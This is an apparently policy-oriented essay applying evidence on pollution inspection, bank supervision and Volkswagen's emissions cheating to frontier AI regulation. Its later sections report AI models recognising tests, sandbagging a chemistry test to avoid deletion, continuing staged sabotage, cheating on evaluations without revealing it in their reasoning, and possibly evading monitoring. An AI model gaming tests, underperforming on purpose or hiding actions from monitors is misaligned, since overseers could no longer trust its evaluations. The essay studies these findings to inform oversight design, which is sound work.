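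However, discretion helps only if the regulator is informed and willing to act. If the threefold advantage held elsewhere, an agency that chose which sites to visit could skip up to two thirds of its visits and still do no worse than one required to make all of them at random. But a reluctant agency would probably avoid the companies most able to cause it trouble rather than skip visits evenly, and these may well be the ones doing the most harm. In the example above, an inspector who stays away from extreme polluters achieves only 1 unit per visit, which is worse than choosing at random.

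Discretion also makes reluctance harder to detect. When an agency with full discretion doesn't visit a large plant, outsiders can't tell whether it had good reason to think the plant was clean or was afraid of a fight.

A regulator can limit this problem by committing to a number of inspections and letting its inspectors choose most of the targets. It could choose the rest at random and publish the results for both groups. If the inspectors' choices turned up no more violations than the random ones, the inspectors would have to explain why. In the Gujarat experiment, this comparison favored the inspectors' choices.

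Choosing which plants to inspect is useful mainly when a regulator has many more than it can visit. Inspectors who can visit every frontier developer would instead use their judgment to decide which test logs to read, which employees to interview and which claims to check. A law that listed the documents they could examine would prevent them from using their local knowledge, as a fixed inspection timetable does.

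### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better targeting does little if the inspector's report is false. Industrial plants in Gujarat also had private auditors, whom they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and found that it was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant emitted.

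In the experiment, the treated plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The experiment also added back-checks, in which someone else repeated some of the auditor's measurements. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully and falsely certified fewer plants as compliant, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

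In the inspection game, the reform raises the detection rate. Making audits more honest can deter the plants even when adding more audits can't because auditors conceal nearly every violation.

The auditor and the regulator are also in an inspection game, in which the regulator's back-checks are the inspections. An auditor who depends on the plant for next year's contract gains from a false report. Payment from another source removes most of that gain, so even occasional back-checks can keep the auditor honest. The experiment introduced these changes together, so its overall result doesn't show how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the back-checks and let companies keep choosing their auditors might not get the same improvement.

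In the two Gujarat experiments, doubling inspections without improving the regulator's information achieved little, whereas more truthful reports led plants to cut their pollution. The experiments also suggest an inexpensive check on auditors. Honest measurements of many different plants should spread out on both sides of a limit, so a cluster of results just below it is a warning sign even before anyone repeats a measurement.

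### When the polluter knows the schedule

An accurate measurement can mislead if the polluter knows when it will take place. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) studied American air monitors that run only on certain days, on a known schedule. Using satellite data, Zou found that the air in monitored areas was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests they helped produce the difference. The satellite data cover whole areas, so they don't show which plants changed their behaviour.

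Zou's result and the evidence from the paper mills conflict less than they first appear to, because they rest on different data. Shimshack and Ward had only the mills' monthly reports, so they could compare months with and without an inspector. Zou had satellite data, which gave an independent measurement for the days when nobody on the ground was watching. A regulator needs a similar independent source to find out whether companies behave well only under observation. The same difficulty arises with AI models that can recognise a test.

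Of these methods, reforming how auditors are chosen and paid is the easiest to apply to frontier developers, because it requires neither many companies nor a history of violations. Laws that require AI audits, such as the one in Illinois, could have someone other than the developer choose the auditor from the first year. But a regulator with five reports a year would have little chance of spotting a suspicious cluster of results, so it would have to rely more on back-checks. It would also need auditors who don't hope to work for the developers later.

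## Bank supervision: rules that force a reluctant regulator to act

The fines in Shimshack and Ward's study averaged $48,000, too little to close a large paper mill. A bank supervisor may have to shut down a whole bank, which can cost jobs, cut off local borrowers and frighten depositors at other banks. Supervisors therefore often choose not to act on a violation or weakness they know about, a practice called forbearance. The United States has a long record of forbearance in banking and a law meant to prevent it.

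### Why supervisors wait

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and its assets have fallen to 96. A public insurer covers the deposits, so closing the bank today costs the insurer 4. If the supervisor waits a year, the assets have an even chance of recovering to 102 or falling to 84. Waiting costs the insurer either nothing or 16, for an average of 8, which is twice the cost of closing now.

The official deciding whether to close the bank also has to consider angry borrowers, lost jobs and questions about why nobody acted sooner. Suppose the official treats these as an extra loss, K, on top of the insurer's. Closing now means a loss of 4 + K, while waiting means an expected loss of ½(16 + K), or 8 + K/2, so the official waits if K is more than 8. If there is also an even chance that the official will have changed jobs by then and will escape the consequences, the expected loss from waiting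 halves to 4 + K/4, and the official waits for any K above zero.

The bank's owners also want to wait. They get nothing if the bank closes today, keep 2 if the assets recover, and lose nothing more if the assets fall, because the insurer covers the loss. They will take this gamble even though it lowers the average value of the assets from 96 to 93. A supervisor who decides case by case also ignores that banks take more risks in the first place when they expect leniency. This is the problem of time inconsistency.

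Waiting is sometimes the right decision. If the assets in the example could fall only to 94, waiting would cost the insurer 3 on average and closing would cost 4.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and they became insolvent. Regulators loosened capital requirements and let many stay open. Some then made risky loans in the hope of recovering, and closing them later cost taxpayers far more than closing them at the start would have.

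The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar leniency towards commercial banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of these cases, supervision neither raised capital nor corrected the underlying problems. Regulators could choose from many measures but preferred to work informally with the banks. In a related 1991 summary, GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It proposed a system of tripwires, under which regulators would have to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

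### Prompt Corrective Action

In 1991, Congress adopted a version of this idea called Prompt Corrective Action (PCA). GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) describes it as a response to weak oversight during the bank and thrift crisis of the 1980s. The law relies mainly on capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 96, it can lose 4 before its depositors or their insurer lose anything.

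Regulators use several ratios to sort banks into five categories. Two of the ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. One uses Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, and the other uses total capital, which also includes some long-term debt and reserves. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with total assets, without risk weights. The thresholds below, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), applied during the 2008 financial crisis.

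| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Regulator can restrict deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must take tougher measures, which may include removing managers |
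| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank that fails any one of the three tests counts as undercapitalised. It becomes critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, a strict measure of shareholders' money, falls to 2 percent of total assets or less. A bank that has just reached that threshold still has some capital on its books, so closing it promptly could in principle cost the insurer nothing.

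Under the statute, the banking agencies "shall" take prompt corrective action. That word removes the choice that made forbearance possible, but regulators keep discretion in several places. They set the capital levels by regulation, and they can move a bank to a lower category if they find it unsafe. The last step is mandatory closure, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manages along with insuring deposits. The FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) includes procedures for delaying a mandatory closure, extending the deadline and granting an exception.

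A companion provision covers management, pay and the quality of a bank's assets, which is closer to what GAO had proposed. But it lets the regulator decide whether to demand a plan when a bank falls short. The regulator must issue a public order only if the bank then fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. GAO reports that regulators made limited use of this power.

### What the law achieved

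Few banks failed in the prosperous years after 1992, so PCA had its first serious test in the 2008 crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without first entering those categories. Of the 299 that did not fail, only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

All 270 failures caused losses to the insurance fund, although preventing such losses was a main purpose of the law. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

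This comparison probably understates what the law achieved, because both groups of banks operated under it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid crossing the thresholds. If so, much of the benefit came from banks that never crossed one, and GAO's comparison of failed banks can't measure that benefit.

Regulators also told GAO that PCA helped state authorities close critically undercapitalised banks, often despite heavy pressure to forbear. The 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which raised their bids. So some evidence suggests that the law made regulators firmer, but there is much less evidence that it made them act early enough.

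### A trigger that came too late

A bank's capital falls only after the bank recognises its losses. When a borrower stops paying, the bank first records the loan as overdue and may not write down its value until much later. GAO found that at the end of 2007, overdue loans and similar problem assets made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1 percent at healthy banks. The failed banks also had 59 percent of their lending in commercial property, compared with 39 percent at the healthy banks.

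Banks were often close to failure by the time their capital fell below a threshold. Nearly half of the banks that failed after entering the PCA process had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Forty percent of them skipped the first step and entered the process as significantly or critically undercapitalised. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) likewise concluded that regulators had applied PCA appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and PCA's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

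Supervisors usually knew about the problems much earlier. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had appeared on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no formal or informal enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. This share fell to about 22 percent for later failures. Supervisors could have acted on the early signs, but the law compelled them to act only when capital had already run down.

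GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's assets. An earlier trigger flags more failing banks but also more healthy ones. If 3 percent of 8,000 banks will fail, a trigger that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 192 failing banks and 388 healthy ones. About two thirds of the flagged banks would then have a good case against mandatory action, and regulators might soon come under pressure to weaken the rule.

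### The same banks under different examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) examines how much leniency depends on the supervisor by comparing state and federal examiners' ratings of the same banks. The history of forbearance doesn't show this, because lenient supervisors may simply oversee different banks. The study uses a rule that makes the two kinds of examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. Each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and not its condition. Any systematic difference in the ratings of a given bank should therefore come from the examiners.

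Federal and state examiners both rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The combined score is called the CAMELS rating. Agarwal and colleagues, in a 2013 manuscript covering 1996 to 2010, found that federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

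When it was the federal examiners' turn to inspect them, the same banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a tougher inspection. The numbers a trigger relies on therefore depend partly on who checks them.

State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment increased the gap between state and federal ratings by about 50 percent. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners moved into private finance more often were less lenient.

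The rotation is good evidence that state examiners gave more favorable ratings, but it can't establish which ratings were right. Banks with a larger past gap between state and federal ratings were more likely to get into trouble later. With a gap one standard deviation larger, a bank was about 40 percent more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5. This fits the view that leniency delayed necessary action, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it caused the trouble. The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study is about early warnings, not decisions to close a bank.

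### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how SVB put much of the money from new deposits into long-term securities when interest rates were low. The securities lost value when rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

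In a letter introducing its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and board, but also the Fed's own supervisors, who "failed to take forceful enough action". PCA did not help, because the bank's regulatory capital did not reflect most of the losses on its securities. In August 2022, supervisors had given the bank's capital the highest rating.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings criticising how the bank managed its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022, then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they had not delivered when the bank failed.

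Supervisory staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, but they dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The bank received a satisfactory rating shortly before a new supervisory team took over, and the new team was reluctant to reverse it so soon.

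The review had the benefit of hindsight, and it describes the root cause of the delays as difficult to establish. But of the 31 findings still open when SVB closed, 15 had been open for more than a year, and five of those 15 were in the class that supervisors label as requiring immediate attention.

A rule could force supervisors to escalate any urgent finding that a bank hasn't resolved within 12 months. It would have forced them to escalate SVB's urgent liquidity findings in November 2022, four months before the bank failed. But supervisors could avoid the rule by not opening a finding. SVB's supervisors noticed weaknesses in its management of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, yet gave only written advice or verbal comments until November 2022.

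### What could serve as AI's capital ratio

PCA works as a commitment because officials can calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts and compare it with a fixed threshold. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure. The computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to measure, and a regulator can learn it before release, but it is a poor indicator of whether the developer tested the model properly. Incident counts measure harm more directly but, like capital ratios, change only after something has gone wrong. Tests for dangerous capabilities could give an earlier warning, though a developer that runs its own tests has some control over the results.

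Capital measures how close a bank is to failure, and it also absorbs losses. A developer with a poor test score has nothing similar to protect the public if the regulator acts late. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance or deposit money against future harm, but no sum could undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

The age of unresolved findings may be the most practical trigger, despite the weakness seen at SVB. A regulator could bar a developer from releasing a more capable model while a serious finding about the current one has been open for more than 90 days. The regulator wouldn't have to quantify the overall danger. Outside evaluators should also be able to open findings, so that the regulator couldn't avoid the rule by not opening any.

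Any threshold would partly be a guess, because an AI regulator has no record comparable to the nearly 300 bank failures that GAO could use to test its warning signs.

### Too important to restrain

Bank regulators are most afraid of damaging a firm when it is large. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. In the 2008 crisis, regulators used emergency powers to help some large banks because they believed that letting these banks fail would impose large losses on creditors and threaten confidence in the whole system.

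Politicians have made a related argument about AI, though mostly about the industry rather than any one developer. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But that November, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it.

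If Sacks is right, a government can restrain one developer because customers can turn to its competitors. Restraining all of them at once is harder, especially if they warn that a foreign rival will overtake them. A mandatory trigger can require a regulator to act against many firms at once. The average number of banks in PCA's three lowest categories rose from fewer than 10 a quarter in 2006 and 2007 to about 132 between 2008 and September 2010. If one new attack worked against every developer's models, an AI trigger could likewise apply to all of them in the same week, and the pressure to suspend the rule would then be strongest.

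Governments may also come to depend on a developer's models. An army or tax office that runs on one company's models would suffer if the regulator switched them off. But an AI regulator, unlike a bank supervisor, can block the next model and leave the current one running. Customers then miss an improvement but keep the service they rely on. In the earlier example, this lowers K, the official's own cost of acting, and makes the threat easier to believe.

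The AI regulator can also be more open than a bank supervisor. Bank supervisors have reason to fear that public criticism will start a run, and their informal agreements with banks are confidential. An AI developer has no depositors whose withdrawals could make it fail in a day, so its regulator could usually publish a finding, perhaps without details that would help an attacker, and let outsiders see how long it remains unresolved.

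However, an AI regulator has no counterpart to the FDIC, whose insurance fund pays when another agency waits too long to act. The fund fell from about $51 billion at the start of 2007 to about minus $21 billion at the end of 2009, and losses like these give the FDIC a strong reason to want other supervisors to act early. When an AI regulator waits too long, the harm falls on the public, which takes no part in the regulator's decisions.

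The examiner study also suggests some caution about leaving enforcement to a developer's home state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which would bear much of the economic cost of restraining them. State bank examiners were more lenient when their states' economies were weak, and California's officials could be tempted to do the same if the AI industry ran into trouble. The evidence comes from much smaller companies, so it doesn't show that California will be lenient. But it is a reason to let a second authority with less at stake in the local economy act when the first one doesn't.

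## Tests the tested party can recognise: Volkswagen and AI evaluations

A trigger that forces a supervisor to act is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory capital ratio was calculated according to the rules but left out most of the bank's losses. The regulator's problem is harder when a company knows exactly what the test will look like, because the company can prepare for the test while ignoring the rule.

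If a regulator commits to testing every product with one published procedure, the company's cheapest response may be a product that complies only during that procedure. The regulator would then test every release as promised without deterring violations outside the test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Until 2015, carmakers in the United States and Europe got approval for a new model mainly by measuring its exhaust in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed engine software that recognised these conditions and fully turned on the emission controls. In normal driving the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and respiratory disease.

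The EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015. It covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Outside researchers had found the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, hoping to show European regulators that diesels could meet the stricter American limits. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed in the laboratory, but the university reported in May 2014 that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

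Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after California and the EPA made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016.

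US law already banned such software and allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion for the cars sold in the United States. In the inspection game, p was 1 and the penalty was severe, but the detection rate d was close to zero. Regulators also had earlier warnings. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled similar charges with the US government, and in 2011 the European Commission's own research centre published road tests in which diesel cars' emissions were well above the European limit.

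Both authorities changed their tests. A week after its announcement, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under other normal driving conditions, but did not disclose which ones. The European Union, which had begun work on a road test before the scandal, required it for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2019. At first, a car could pass the road test while emitting up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

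A regulator can deter cheating without road-testing every model. With the payoffs used earlier, road-testing one model in five is enough if the laboratory test catches no cheaters and the road test catches them all.

### A model that behaves differently under test

An AI regulator faces this problem with both the developer and the model. The developer can prepare for a known evaluation, as Volkswagen did, and the model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from a model's tendency to consider whether it is in a test and act on the answer. If a model has the ability but never acts on it, its test results remain valid.

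Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently in tests, but an AI model can develop such a difference without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, in which OpenAI's o3 model developed reasoning about how others would test and score it. This happened during training aimed only at capabilities. A law that punishes deliberate deception may then apply to nobody. The developer still benefits from the flattering result, so it has little reason to look for the cause unless the law holds it responsible for the difference in behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

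### What evaluators have found

Some of the evidence comes from what models write while they reason. Li and colleagues report that Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its test runs for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals. In the system card, a report published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put the share of such remarks at 20 percent early in training and 80 percent later. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

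Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly, using up to five questions about where a record came from. The test set has 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three closed developers, OpenAI (0.83), Google (0.87) and Anthropic (0.89), the newest model scored highest. Part of Anthropic's rise may reflect model size, since its lowest score came from a small model.

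Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the choice of records. Which model had written the real-use records explained about 11 percent of the variation in their ratings, and it could change the ranking of the models.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering a model's internal signals linked to test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo in which o3 deliberately did badly in chemistry after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. That was one staged case, so it shows that deliberate underperformance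 is possible but not how common it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to build tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company and gave four models research tasks that they could sabotage. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused the work. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test.

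Souly and colleagues simulated ordinary coding sessions convincingly. When they paired simulated sessions with real ones, the best model identified the simulated session 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But the models recognised the sabotage tasks as tests much more reliably, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. This limits how far AI evaluators can copy the road test, which consists of ordinary driving on public roads. A test for sabotage has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, which models rarely meet in normal work.

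Kirk, Souly and colleagues later tested four newer Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. When it placed the models in situations where sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. A score of zero could mean that a model would never continue sabotage or that it recognised the test, and AISI raised growing evaluation awareness as a concern.

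Inspectors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to settle the question. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's analysis of cheating in cybersecurity tests. In 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, its reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action. Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87 percent of its cases. An inspector who read only the reasoning would detect at most 60 percent of the first model's cases and 13 percent of the second's. With the earlier payoffs, a detection rate of 13 percent is too low for any number of inspections to deter cheating. An inspector who can also see the model's actions should detect more.

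### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make a capability test almost impossible to interpret, as the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

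METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
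| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model and test runs. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom with the standard method and almost 900 times when the attempts are left out.

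METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### What a legal threshold would mean

Suppose a law placed extra duties on every model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would fall below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it otherwise. If the law didn't specify how to score cheating, whoever chose the scoring method would decide whether the duties applied to Sol.

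Fixing the method wouldn't settle the matter either, because both intervals in the table include 24 hours. With either method, the developer couldn't prove that Sol was below the line and the regulator couldn't prove that it was above, so the outcome would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

The scoring method also affects developers' incentives. If cheating counts as failure, it lowers a model's measured capability, so a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold has little reason to prevent it. Counting unresolved cheating as success would overstate some models' abilities but give the developer a reason to prevent cheating. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so someone other than the developer should control those too.

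At least one American legal category already depends on a test. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* notes that Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to define a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is secret, developers will find it harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't check whether the result depends on choices like METR's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large developers instead of particular models. A regulator can establish a company's size far more easily than a model's time horizon. The proposal would settle which companies to supervise, but the regulator would still have to judge whether a given model was safe to release.

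### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

Putting the burden of proof on the developer works for only some requirements. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* models a provider that pays a fee to enter a market and then earns revenue that depends on its test results. The regulator wants to set the revenue so that compliant providers expect to recover the fee and non-compliant ones stay out.

The main theorem is that the regulator can do this only if a random mixture of non-compliant systems is always non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary.) Suppose a medical AI must be right more than 75 percent of the time for men and also for women. Model A is right 95 percent of the time for men and 65 percent for women, and model B is the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability is right 80 percent of the time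 for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the revenue. The mixture's expected revenue is the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither recovers the fee, the mixture doesn't either. But this would also keep out an honest model that is right 80 percent of the time for both groups, because it produces the same test results.

Checklists often have this weakness, because a provider that misses any one item is non-compliant. The regulator could set a minimum for average accuracy instead. A, B and the mixture all average 80 percent, so a provider gains nothing by mixing, but the rule admits a model that is wrong for women 35 percent of the time. Alternatively, the regulator could exclude every possible mixture of non-compliant systems and accept that some honest providers will stay out.

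The method can work well when the requirement has the right form. In an experiment on classifying bird photographs, a compliant model's licence grew to the maximum value of 250, against a fee of 15. A model that often relied on the picture's background could not recover its fee.

These results assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it will for customers. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the regulator is enforcing the requirement only on the model's behaviour in tests.

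### Auditing what companies report

A regulator that can't test everything itself may ask developers for reports and check some of them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that commits to an audit probability for each possible report before people decide what to claim. Their examples include welfare benefits and loans.

In one numerical example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant who wrongly claims 2 pays a penalty of 4 if audited. With audit probability p, the false claim is worth 2 − 4p and the truth is worth 1, so applicants report truthfully if p is above 1/4 and are indifferent if it is exactly 1/4. Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would do what suits the inspector, but Das and colleagues assume it would do what is worst for the agency. Under their assumption, the agency's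 payoff is 0.25 at a rate of exactly 1/4 and almost 1.875 just above it. No rate is the best, because the agency could always lower any rate above 1/4 a little further, but in practice it should stay safely above 1/4.

The agency never audits claims for the lower payment, since nobody gains by making a false one. An AI regulator should likewise concentrate its audits on reports that a model falls below a danger threshold, because a developer that reports a dangerous model takes on more duties and so has little reason to invent the danger.

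Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of reports before setting its audit rates. This result requires that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments and that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern. The second condition doesn't hold for five frontier developers, so a regulator might learn something useful by comparing their reports before setting audit rates.

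The model assumes that an audit always exposes a false report. If audits exposed only 1/4 or less of the false reports they examined, the agency in the example could audit every claim and still not ensure truthful reporting. An auditor can check a welfare applicant's savings against bank records, but has no equally reliable way to check a claim about how an AI system behaves outside tests.

### Whether anyone can verify compliance

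*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that the difficulty of verification undermines attempts to control frontier AI development. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count fissile material, but training an AI system leaves no comparable trace, the methods are public, and anyone with a model's weights can copy them in seconds. Koonin adds that a bank can't escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models.

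*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative technology, though verifying some would require major investment.

This dispute is mostly about whether governments can find and check developers in other countries. A domestic regulator already knows which companies to inspect. A company that moved abroad would probably still want American and European customers, which gives those governments some leverage, but they would lose most of it if the company published its model weights. Koonin supports domestic oversight. He would require developers to document capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to give a government body access. He also sees merit in supervision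 modelled on bank examiners. He doubts that a formal safety test before release would work, because the risks are broad and the technology moves quickly. The evidence on evaluation awareness strengthens his case against relying on such a test, as well as the case for inspectors with access to more than test results.

METR had some of this access. OpenAI let it see Sol's raw reasoning and told it about incidents during internal use. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model's misbehaviour. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, and it couldn't rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

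Evaluators with access also need independence from the developer. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says that its conclusions didn't change, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares AI companies' disclosures without independent checks to unaudited company accounts. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the developers, that would test models they volunteer. Tech Policy Press objects that this leaves the measurement with the institutions being tested. The audits in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, support that objection.

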